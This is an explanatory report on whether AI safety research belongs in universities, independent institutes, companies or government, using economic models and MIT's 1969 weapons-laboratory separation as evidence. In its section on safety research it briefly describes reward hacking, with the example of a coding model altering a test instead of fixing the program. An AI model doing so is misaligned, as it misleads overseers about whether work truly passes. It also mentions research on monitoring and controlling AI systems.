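# Where Safety-Critical AI Research Should Be Housed: Universities, Independent Institutes or Companies

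## The question and its background

Universities, nonprofit institutes and government bodies all do research on powerful artificial intelligence (AI), but companies build nearly all of the strongest systems. People disagree about which of these institutions should do the research that public safety depends on. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies make.

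American universities once faced a similar question about weapons research. From the Second World War onwards, several ran large laboratories for the armed forces. Between about 1967 and 1973, amid protests against the Vietnam War, some universities sold these laboratories, spun them off as separate organisations or closed them, while others kept theirs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory but kept Lincoln Laboratory. In this report, a separation is when a university stops owning or managing a laboratory by any of these routes. Many protesters instead wanted conversion, in which the university would keep the laboratory but switch its work to civilian purposes. What happened to the research afterwards is some of the best evidence on whether moving research to a different institution changes the work.

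Who owns and funds an institution might affect the research it does. The owner appoints the director, signs the contracts and usually decides whether staff may publish. The sponsor, meaning the agency, firm or donor that pays for most of the work, chooses which proposals to fund and whether to renew the funding. Neither has to give an order to influence the research. A laboratory head who needs next year's budget will tend to propose the project that the sponsor is likely to want, and then hire people who can do it.

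Scientists worried about military influence over research as soon as the Second World War ended. While the government's wartime research office was winding down, Time magazine put the military's planned research spending at $135 million to $175 million, against about $30 million a year for all American universities before the war. It reported widespread fear that the Army and Navy would end up "calling the tune". The outcome was more mixed. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, credits the Navy's research office with a "benign sponsorship" that paid for open, basic science on campus and respected academic freedom. Killian had been president of MIT, which received a lot of military money, so he was hardly a detached witness. Still, his example suggests that an institution's behaviour depends on the terms of its funding as well as on who provides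 it.

### Safety research, capability research and frontier models

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training a model on thousands of solved programming problems so that it can repair more software faults. Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system may do. One long-standing safety problem is reward hacking, in which a system trained to earn a high score finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. A coding model might alter the test instead of fixing the program. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists reward hacking among the five problems that formed the field's first technical agenda, along with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

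The two kinds of research also need different evidence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI work demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety work has to establish what nobody can make it do, even by trying hard. A score of 99.9% on a test would please a capability researcher, but a safety researcher would be more interested in the other 0.1%. Successful safety research is often bad news for whoever owns the system, which is one reason why the choice of where to house it may matter more than in most sciences.

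In practice, safety and capability research overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Both kinds of research also need specialised computer chips, which are scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. These shares are assumptions, not figures from any company's accounts, but they illustrate the trade-off. While a chip is running a safety experiment, the developer can't use it to earn money or improve the next model.

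A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when the company released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, so California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the total includes later rounds of training. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but a model that exceeds it still counts as a frontier model after newer models have surpassed it. The time-bound definition is the one that matters for comparing institutions.

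### How universities came to run weapons laboratories

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little science outside agriculture. It had done almost all its First World War research in its own and the military's laboratories (Dale and Moy, 2000, *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*). In June 1940 a group of scientists led by Vannevar Bush, who headed a private research foundation, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up the National Defense Research Committee. The committee had eight members and no laboratories, and at its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to contract research out instead of doing it itself. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes this as a radical step for the period.

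A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, again under Bush. By the time it closed, the agency had spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts. Killian counts over 800 of these with nonprofit institutions, most of them universities, worth more than $330 million. Universities won so much of the work partly because they already had the scientists. The armed forces had no large scientific establishment of their own, and Bush's staff, who were in a hurry, favoured institutions that needed the fewest new recruits and buildings. This preference concentrated the money, and MIT alone received 64.9% of the value of the radar contracts. Its radar laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

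According to Gross and Sampat, the contracts typically named a problem and a date for the final report, and let researchers choose the method. They ran for short periods, often about six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension. But researchers also worked under secrecy restrictions. A wartime report in Time described soldiers guarding the laboratories at MIT, technical journals that had shrunk by up to half, and nearly three in four physicists working on military problems.

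Most of the secret campus projects shut down quickly when the war ended, and by Killian's account practically all universities then banned secret work from their campuses. A few still managed large laboratories, mainly off campus. Johns Hopkins University continued to run its Applied Physics Laboratory, and the University of California Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the atomic bomb. Other laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory, were new. Dale and Moy report that the University of Chicago asked to stop managing nuclear production plants in peacetime because it thought the task incompatible with education, and a chemical company took over. Even so, the number of research centres of this general type, some run by universities and some by other operators, grew from 23 in 1951 to 74 in 1969.

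Dale and Moy point out that the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research, could have absorbed their laboratories but chose not to, mainly because the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service. The scientists expected better pay and more freedom in a university or a company. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), prepared by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, is the most detailed account of the military's reasoning. When the Army created a centre for the scientific study of military operations in 1948, it chose Johns Hopkins to run it, hoping that a university's name and atmosphere would attract the best minds and protect their intellectual independence. The Air Force saw the same difficulties with pay and recruitment, but it doubted that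 any university would want a highly secret project, so it placed its own new research group, RAND, inside an aircraft company, where it stayed for about two years.

Much of the evidence for these reasons comes from founders and the laboratories themselves. Sandia, a weapons laboratory, published Dale and Moy's history, for example. The point about pay also has support from a critic, the House Appropriations Committee, which complained in the 1960s that contracts with nonprofit bodies were often "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". The claim about independence is harder to confirm. The Office of Technology Assessment describes recurring conflict between centres that wanted to pursue free research and sponsors that wanted immediately useful results, so the Army did not always welcome the independence it had hoped to get.

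### Classified research, FFRDCs and four possible homes

Classified research has methods or results that may by law be shared only with people who hold a government security clearance. It fits badly into a university because a student cannot publish it as a thesis and a colleague without clearance cannot check it. The Office of Technology Assessment cites this conflict with open inquiry as one reason research centres tended to move from universities to independent nonprofit corporations over time.

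Many of the laboratories in this history have or had the legal status of a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). An FFRDC is run by a university, nonprofit or firm and works mainly for one US agency under a long-term agreement. Until 1967 the government called these bodies federal contract research centres. Gallo's report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), explains that the criteria set that year required a centre to receive at least 70% of its money from the federal government. In the 2025 fiscal year, the country's 41 centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development, 98.4% of it federal money, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, a report from NCSES, the government's science statistics office.

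The status gives the centre access to confidential government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, the centre must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. The 15 university affiliated research centres have a similar status, but they must belong to a university and have education as part of their mission.

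An FFRDC is a kind of contract, then, and does not fix who owns or manages the laboratory. The official register, NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), has MIT running Lincoln Laboratory, the nonprofit RAND Corporation running four centres and a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell running Sandia. For AI research the choice is likewise among four homes:

- a university, which also teaches, and where permanent academic staff have some protection if they criticise their employer;
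- an independent institute, meaning a nonprofit research body owned by neither a university, a company nor a government, though it may lean heavily on one donor or agency;
- a company, which answers to its owners and, in the case of AI developers, has the models;
- a government body, which answers to ministers or legislators and usually has to live with public-sector pay.

Each type of institution has a recognisable weakness. Experts quoted in the interview study *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about the neutrality and rigour of research from companies with products to sell. Some also noted that both companies and nonprofits often lack the formal ethics review that governs research on people. The study also stresses that industry has much to offer in talent and in data from systems in actual use. Interviews like these record informed opinion and cannot show how much the type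 of institution changes the research.

A laboratory's owner and sponsor can be different organizations. A university manages Lincoln Laboratory, for example, and the Defense Department sponsors it. A laboratory can therefore change owners and keep the same sponsor, in which case there is some reason to expect its work to stay much the same.

### Direction, openness, oversight and access

Direction means what researchers study and who chooses it. The result is good when researchers partly set their own agenda and work on possible harm keeps its place after it stops being useful to the sponsor. It is bad when the sponsor's immediate needs fill the whole agenda. For a defence laboratory after separation, a simpler measure is whether the share of weapons work fell, held steady or rose. For AI, topic counts give a rough measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the most theoretical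 branch of safety research, shrank from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models grew as chatbots spread. Such a shift may reflect the sponsors' wishes or a change in the problems, so topic counts need some evidence about the cause to go with them.

Openness concerns who may see the results. Complete publication is too simple a standard, because some results, such as a working bomb design, are dangerous to release. A laboratory does well on openness if outsiders can read and check its methods and findings, and if it withholds only what poses a specific danger. It does badly if it also hides what would embarrass its owner or help a competitor. Outsiders have trouble detecting this second kind of secrecy. Anyone can look up a university's ban on classified work, but a company's decision not to publish usually leaves no trace.

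Oversight concerns who can question or stop the work. The overseer has to know what is going on, have the power to halt it, and not stand to lose by using that power. Few arrangements meet all three conditions. The Defense Department, for example, must approve each piece of work at the centres it sponsors before the work goes on contract, as Gallo notes, and agencies review the need for a centre at least every five years. This supervision is close, but the department is also the customer, so it is poorly placed to ask whether the work should be done at all. Oversight is adequate when somebody outside the line of payment has enough information and authority to change a project, which rules out a committee that can only advise or that learns of a project after it is finished.

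Access is the ability to examine and experiment on a model, its training data and the computing power behind it. The other three are not worth much without it. A university group might choose its own questions, publish everything and answer to an independent board, and still learn little about a frontier model if it can only type questions into the public version. Good access would let outsiders run and repeat their own experiments on current models, and the developer could not withdraw it because it disliked a finding. Under bad access, researchers have to join the company to see anything important, and can no longer see it after they leave.

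FFRDCs are a precedent for giving outsiders this sort of privileged access without making them owners. But an FFRDC that holds other people's confidential data cannot publish freely from it, so gaining access may mean giving up some openness.

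## What economic theory says about where research belongs

Economists traditionally justify public funding of basic research on the grounds that firms do too little of it, because a firm cannot capture the full value of a discovery that competitors can also use. This is a good reason for a subsidy, but the government could pay it to a company's laboratory just as easily as to a university. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) use a mathematical model to give a reason for putting some research in a different kind of institution. Anyone applying the model's conclusion to a particular laboratory still has to check whether its assumptions fit.

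### Freedom at the university, direction in the firm

In the model, universities and firms differ in who chooses the work. A university commits to letting scientists decide what to work on and how. A firm can't credibly promise this, because its managers could later, for instance, buy only the equipment that suits the project they prefer. Scientists value the freedom, so they will work at a university for lower pay.

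An idea passes through a fixed number of stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative approach, which will not. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of the finished product;
- p, the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist takes the practical approach;
- α, the chance that the scientist would prefer the practical approach anyway;
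- R, the wage the scientist could earn outside research;
- z, the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less attractive approach.

Nobody knows in advance which approach the scientist will prefer. The university pays R, and the stage succeeds with probability α × p, because the scientist takes the practical approach only if they prefer it. The firm requires the practical approach, which raises the probability of success to p, but it has to pay R + (1 − α) × z because scientists want compensation for the risk of having to do work they dislike.

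At the last stage, the firm's control therefore adds (1 − α) × p × V to the expected payoff and (1 − α) × z to the wage bill. Dividing both by (1 − α) shows that the last stage belongs in a firm if p × V is greater than z, and otherwise in a university. The same rule applies to earlier stages, with the value of reaching the next stage in place of V. That value is smaller the further the idea is from the market, so early stages tend to belong in universities and late ones in firms, and it is never best to move an idea from a firm back to a university.

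In this invented example, an idea has three stages left and would be worth $4.6 million if all three succeeded. Both p and α are 0.5, R is $100,000 and z is $400,000, so a university scientist costs $100,000 per stage and a company scientist $300,000. The calculation starts from the last stage, because the value of each stage depends on what comes after it. Amounts in the calculation are in thousands of dollars.

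| Stage | Value of succeeding | p × value (compare with z = 400) | Expected payoff in a firm | Expected payoff in a university | Better home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 1,050 | Firm |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | Firm |
| 1 | 700 | 350 | 50 | 75 | University |

In this example, the university should do the first stage and then hand the idea over to a firm. But a firm would still make $50,000 on the first stage if it could get the idea for almost nothing, so a university office that sold ideas to the first bidder would sell this one too soon. Selling early would double the chance of a finished product, from 6.25% to 12.5%, and is a mistake only because the extra labour costs more than the extra chance is worth.

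Selling an idea to a firm early does more damage when the laboratory can choose how many scientists to hire. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the best policy keeps the first three stages in a university and gives the product a 7.8% chance of success. Selling after the first stage cuts the chance to 4.4%, because the firm finds scientists expensive and hires only about two for the next stage. Part of this gap arises because the example assumes that university scientists work for nothing. Selling early does further damage if the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research. Firms will ignore new lines that are too far from a payoff to cover scientists' wages, so the university should keep the idea for longer.

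Some evidence supports the assumption about pay. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biology PhDs and found that jobs offering more freedom, or encouraging publication, paid roughly 20–30% less. Another study followed 49 firms backed by venture capital and found that only one changed its core business, which fits the idea that firms develop their ideas narrowly. But Aghion and colleagues concede that the second study is not a sharp test of that idea.

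The model's weakest point when applied to AI safety is V, because it assumes that the product is worth the same to its owner as to society. Much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who never deal with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose that in the example the owner stood to gain only $1.2 million of the $4.6 million. A firm would still do the third stage, but it wouldn't do the second, on which it would lose $150,000, even though a university could do that stage at a clear benefit to society. For safety research, the old argument about discoveries that firms can't profit from therefore adds to the argument about freedom.

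### One task that is easy to measure and one that is not

Scientists in that model have one task at a time, but people at an AI company may be responsible for both an AI system's performance and its safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. They start with a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Such pay would encourage teachers to work harder on basic skills, but also to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests miss.

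When one task is impossible to measure, their formula for the best bonus on the other task comes down to this:

b = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + N)

Here b is the bonus per unit of measured work. B₁ and B₂ are what a little more measured and unmeasured work would be worth to the employer, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. N grows with the error in the measurement and the employee's dislike of risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 15. If k is 0.5, the numerator is 2.5 and a small bonus makes sense. If k is 0.8, the numerator is −2 and the employer would do better to pay no bonus. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, k is negative. If k is −0.2, for example, the numerator is 13, so the employer should pay a larger bonus than if the unmeasured task did not exist.

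Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. This depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems realistic for researchers. The theory has some support from other industries. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

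AI capability is easier to measure than safety, because anyone can run a benchmark and compare scores. Few people check safety results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was small and one person coded it, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is about 28%.

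An employer could try to fix this by rewarding scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They gave several dozen language models a capability score, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and checked how closely it tracked the models' safety scores. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a common test of whether a chatbot gives answers people like. That is close to the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A bonus for a higher MT-Bench score would therefore largely reward building a more capable model. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Not all the safety benchmarks behaved this way, but the researchers found it hard to predict which ones would.

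Using a single set of rewards for safety and capability work is therefore likely to pull people towards capability, even if every manager wants safety. Researchers' accounts of commercial pressure are a more direct test of whether this happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then have strong bonuses without neglecting anything important.

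The argument for separating safety research from work that is easier to measure is the closest the theory comes to a case for moving that research out of AI companies. Two teams in one company would satisfy the argument, as long as the safety team had flat pay and its own budget. Separate teams solve the problem of individual pay, but the company itself still has two tasks, and its investors and customers can measure one much better than the other. The company also decides how many chips the safety team gets, so under that pressure it can still leave the team with too few.

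### How much profit-seeking companies spend on safety

Companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the firms money, and more training makes accidents rarer.

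Whether anyone spends too little depends on the benchmark. Tsoy compares spending with the level that would maximise the whole industry's profits, and with the level that would maximise those profits plus what consumers gain from the products.

- The provider may spend too little by both benchmarks. Its training helps every firm at once, but it gets back only the part of the benefit that it can win in negotiations over fees. If ten firms each gained $1 million from some extra training and the provider could claim 40% of that, it would spend at most $4 million to create $10 million of benefit (these numbers are invented).
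- The firms generally spend too much by the industry-profit benchmark. Each wants lower accident costs than its rivals, and part of the gain is business taken from them. When consumers count as well, the firms overspend only if competition is strong enough. By Tsoy's formula, if their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, this takes at least eight firms.

The firms as a group would sometimes be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they can't arrange this through one-to-one negotiations, and competition law might restrict a joint deal. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers total spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

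These results apply to ordinary accidents that a company can reduce by collecting more data. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and neither benchmark counts the direct harm accidents do to consumers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the catastrophic case, in which several companies race for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all of them have. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. With three companies, the race through the most dangerous period takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on capability research.

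Gan's illustration assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so its numbers are a scenario and not a forecast. They are more informative as a comparison between policies. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the chance to 53.6%, whereas the common limit on research lowers it to 4.1%. Competition pushes Tsoy's firms to spend more on safety but Gan's companies to take more risk, mainly because a travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, while the companies in Gan's race share the damage.

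### What the models predict

Aghion and colleagues predict that firms will pursue a narrower range of projects than universities. Their model also allows for companies that give researchers some freedom, as Google and 3M did by letting certain employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. Managers supervise projects more closely as the potential profit grows, so researchers have less freedom as a project gets closer to becoming a product. In AI, where a result may go into a product within months, company researchers will probably have little of this freedom. But the model doesn't imply that university researchers will choose safety. They choose what interests them, which benefits the public only if enough of them find safety interesting.

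Openness is mostly an assumption of the 2008 model, in which academics publish unless their university sells the idea. But the model does imply that exclusive ownership closes off side branches that other scientists might have explored. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applies the theory to mouse genetics and therefore looks at how researchers respond when important research materials become more open.

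Gan concludes that if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Gan admits that real publication would be slower and less complete, and that foreign competitors would read it too.

The theory is least useful on oversight. The only supervisor in the 2008 model is a manager who profits from the product, which fails the condition that an overseer should not lose by stopping the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom do explain why organisations use rules when they can't measure results. Forbidding a distraction is sometimes cheaper than rewarding the main job. Tsoy assumes a regulator who enforces safety standards perfectly, which no real regulator does. In Gan's model, safety audits don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Gan applies this to the White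 House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026, and it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

In the 2008 model, universities differ from firms because nobody directs their scientists. University ownership doesn't guarantee that freedom. If a military sponsor approved each project at a university's defence laboratory, the laboratory already worked much like the model's firm. The model therefore suggests that separating the laboratory from the university should have made little difference to the research, unless the university had been protecting the scientists' choices in ways that a new owner would not.

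### Secrecy, separable results and access

The models depend on conditions that weapons research and AI research often fail to meet. One is that university scientists can publish. Stern's evidence suggests that scientists accept lower pay partly so that they can publish, so a university that does classified research loses some of its advantage in recruiting. AI safety research has a milder version of this problem. Publishing a way to get round a model's safeguards, for example, could help people misuse the model.

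Splitting jobs also works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their proof that the employer can group tasks in any way, but they note that a factory worker may always be able to trade quality for speed. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that some safety work is similarly hard to separate. If a safety team's main achievement is a chatbot that people like better, it is doing capability research, even if the work is called safety research. A separate safety institute would have the same problem unless it picked goals that a more capable model would not meet anyway.

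The 2008 model also assumes that a scientist who has an idea has everything needed to develop it. In AI, a researcher may also need a model that only one company has. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* examined how much the main results of 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 depended on frontier capability. A language model did the scoring and could judge 477 of them. Of these, 64.4% needed no AI model or only a weaker one. Stronger models improved another 32.9% but weren't essential, and 2.7% needed a frontier model. Among the most cited work, 7.3% needed one.

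This suggests that outsiders can do a lot, but the sample contains only research that somebody managed to do. If a university group gave up on a question because it couldn't get access to the right model, that question isn't in the data, so 2.7% probably underestimates how much important work needs a frontier model.

### Do safety and capability work help each other?

Leaders of AI companies argue that safety and capability work belong together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2023 that a major reason it exists is that safety research has to use frontier systems. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the separation of safety from capability a "false dichotomy" and said the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is negative, and rewarding capability work also encourages safety work.

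Some evidence supports them. Making a model safer can make it less useful, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies of this loss measure different things and that nobody should assume it is unavoidable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding specially written data to a model's ordinary training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is cheap and fits into their existing training process. Researchers who work for the developer can arrange this more easily.

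Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* grants that building AI and making it safe could go together like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. But it compares the AI world to one in which climate campaigners go to the same parties as fossil fuel executives and might eventually join them. None of the models includes this worry that people will change their minds, because they assume that scientists' preferences don't depend on whom they spend time with.

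*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, disputes the claim that faster progress helps safety. It argues that if capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. Gan's model contains a similar effect, since safety knowledge builds up over time and a slower race lets more of it accumulate before the most capable systems arrive.

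Both sides can be partly right, because progress in one kind of research can help the other while a company short of chips can still neglect safety in its budget. The argument for doing the two together is stronger in some fields than in others. In *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, none of the 43 theoretical papers depended on frontier models. The field with the highest share of papers that did, at 8.9%, was research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, where a weak model can't resist the safeguards enough to test them. Researchers in that field need strong models for their experiments, but they could work at a university or an independent institute if the companies gave them access.

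## MIT: one laboratory separated, one kept

In 1969 MIT ran two large defence laboratories, and it applied the same new rule on weapons work to both. It then gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973, and kept Lincoln Laboratory, which it still runs. The two also shared a major sponsor, so comparing them helps distinguish the effects of separation from changes that would have happened anyway.

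The fullest account of the separation is *Draper at 25*, by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag. The laboratory that left produced it as a souvenir history for the 25th anniversary of its independence. O'Connor had helped to plan the separation and Hoag had sat on the panel that reviewed the laboratory in 1969, so both knew the events well and neither was neutral. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) is a good check on their account. It draws on the panel's archive and on books by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin (1972) and the historian Stuart Leslie (1993). These accounts agree on nearly all the events and disagree mainly about how much the separation mattered.

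### The two laboratories in 1969

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineer, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s with money from the Sperry Gyroscope Company. It came to specialise in inertial guidance, which lets a vehicle track its own position without outside signals. Gyroscopes measure how the vehicle turns, and accelerometers measure how its speed changes. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up these changes to work out where the vehicle is and how to steer it. The method suits spacecraft, and it suits ballistic missiles because an enemy can't jam a system that receives no signals.

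Before 1961 the armed forces provided nearly all the laboratory's research money, according to MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee's review of the university's secrecy rules. Then NASA hired the laboratory to design the guidance for the Apollo missions. By 1969 it had more than 2,000 staff, about half of them on NASA contracts. The Pentagon supplied about $27 million a year, or half the budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (October 1969). That fits the 1967 spending figures in Bridger's archive, which total about $53 million.

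The civilian and military halves of the laboratory had a lot in common. The laboratory's engineers took the layout of Apollo's main measuring unit from the Navy's Polaris missile, with small changes. NASA insisted on keeping Apollo unclassified, but everyone on the laboratory's payroll, including students, needed a security clearance.

Most of the protest concerned Poseidon, the missile that followed Polaris. The laboratory was the Navy's "design agent" for the guidance system, which meant it designed the system, built prototypes and gave companies the drawings they needed to manufacture it. Poseidon could carry several warheads and send each to a different target, and opponents feared this would speed up the arms race.

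Lincoln Laboratory began in the early 1950s, when the Air Force asked MIT for help with air defence. James Killian, then MIT's president, did not want classified research on the main campus, so MIT built the laboratory in the suburbs. By the late 1960s Lincoln was a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) and got 98% of its money from the Defense Department. MIT's public relations office said in a fact sheet that 40% of the laboratory's research was classified. Lincoln's staff worked on radar, satellite communications and ways to tell real warheads from decoys as they fell through the atmosphere.

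MIT was uneasy about both laboratories well before the protests. The MIT review records that the university discussed altering or cutting its ties with them in 1956 and 1963, and that a visiting committee warned against their growth in 1965, but nothing changed on any of these occasions.

### The protest and the Pounds panel

A few physics graduate students proposed a one-day research strike against the military use of science. Professors joined them, but the two groups quarrelled over tactics and split into the students' Science Action Coordinating Committee and the faculty's Union of Concerned Scientists. MIT's administration weakened the strike somewhat by cancelling classes for a day of discussion. On 4 March 1969 speakers often filled a 1,200-seat hall, but the student newspaper reported that work continued about as normal in most laboratories.

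The student committee wanted to convert both of what MIT called its "special laboratories". The best evidence that this could succeed came from Ronald Probstein of MIT's small Fluid Mechanics Laboratory. In 1966 it held $300,000 in defence contracts, all for research relevant to missiles and space flight. Its staff then decided to apply the same knowledge of fluids to smokestacks, smog, desalination and medicine. By 1969 its outside contracts had doubled in value, and only 35% of the money came from defence.

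These figures imply that defence money fell by less than a third, from $300,000 to about $210,000, so most of the change came from finding new sponsors. The Instrumentation Laboratory spent nearly ninety times as much. It would have needed around $27 million a year in civilian contracts to replace its Pentagon funding, just as its largest civilian project was ending.

On 21 April the student committee asked Howard Johnson, MIT's president, to suspend all research on weapons. He refused and instead set up a panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school. Its members included professors, students, staff from both laboratories and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent critic of the war. MIT took on no new classified projects while the panel met.

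Managers at the Instrumentation Laboratory told the panel that Poseidon did not depend on MIT. If the university stopped, they said, Raytheon and General Electric would carry on at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky broadly agreed, although he had resigned his Pentagon posts over the conduct of the Vietnam War. He thought dismantling the laboratory would give the Navy somewhat worse guidance and leave the arms race unchanged. This is a reasonable argument against expecting MIT to slow the arms race by withdrawing, but it doesn't settle whether a university should do the work.

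Lincoln's staff argued that belonging to a university made them more honest advisers. One group leader described how their review had convinced officials that Sentinel, a planned missile defence system, would not be effective. He said an MIT laboratory could give its analysis without worrying about how the sponsor would react.

Other testimony made Lincoln look less detached. Its director admitted under questioning that it had worked on radar to detect moving people after a personal appeal from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. He also admitted that a unit had gone to protect an American camp in Vietnam. Paul Easton, a physicist who had left Lincoln in 1968, said his colleagues did not believe in the missile defence they were working on. He thought the job gradually made people loyal to the officials at the top of the chain of command. Easton was one unhappy former employee, and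 Pounds cut his testimony short, but few other research staff of his rank spoke at any length.

Chomsky argued that because everybody at the Instrumentation Laboratory had to hold a clearance, working there already implied accepting the government's view of national security. Even if staff were honest and chose their projects freely, they would not include people who rejected that view.

Chomsky wanted MIT to keep both laboratories but forbid some kinds of work, including chemical and biological weapons, counter-insurgency and anything that escalated the arms race. A *New York Times* editorial also argued against separation. It predicted that the armed services would build more laboratories of their own or give the contracts to aerospace companies, and that university scientists would lose influence over military policy. Most people who wrote to the panel wanted to leave the laboratories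 alone. Bridger counts 173 letters in favour of the laboratories and 25 against, as well as petitions on both sides.

The panel issued a first report at the end of May and a final one in October. It assumed that MIT would keep both laboratories, and it made four main recommendations:

- find new projects that would make the research less heavily military;
- give students and campus staff more to do with the laboratories;
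- reduce classification and the need for clearances;
- set up a standing committee to advise MIT's president on the laboratories' work.

It also called for an immediate end to the Poseidon work, because it thought MIT should not build prototypes of weapons that were ready to deploy. But the majority declined to judge the country's military policy. Chomsky dissented on this point, arguing that MIT had already made that judgement by accepting the contracts.

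### A year under the new rule

The executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, turned part of this advice into a rule. MIT would take on no new work to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but it could still advance technologies with military uses. Because the rule covered only new commitments, the Poseidon work continued. Morgan and colleagues present the rule as a response to the panel's final report, but Bridger dates it to September 1969, a month before that report appeared.

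Johnson declared the 1969–70 academic year a trial of the new policy. The standing committee, chaired by the chemist John Sheehan, had ten members, including two students and two people from the laboratories. It met in private and reviewed the laboratories' proposed contracts against nine criteria, which Nelkin lists. Some criteria favoured the laboratories, such as the national importance of the problem, the intellectual challenge and whether MIT had something unique to contribute. Others worked against them, such as whether people would immediately identify the project with a weapon. The committee also had to consider the share of basic research, possible civilian uses, the benefit to teaching, how the campus would feel and whether anyone else was reviewing the problem.

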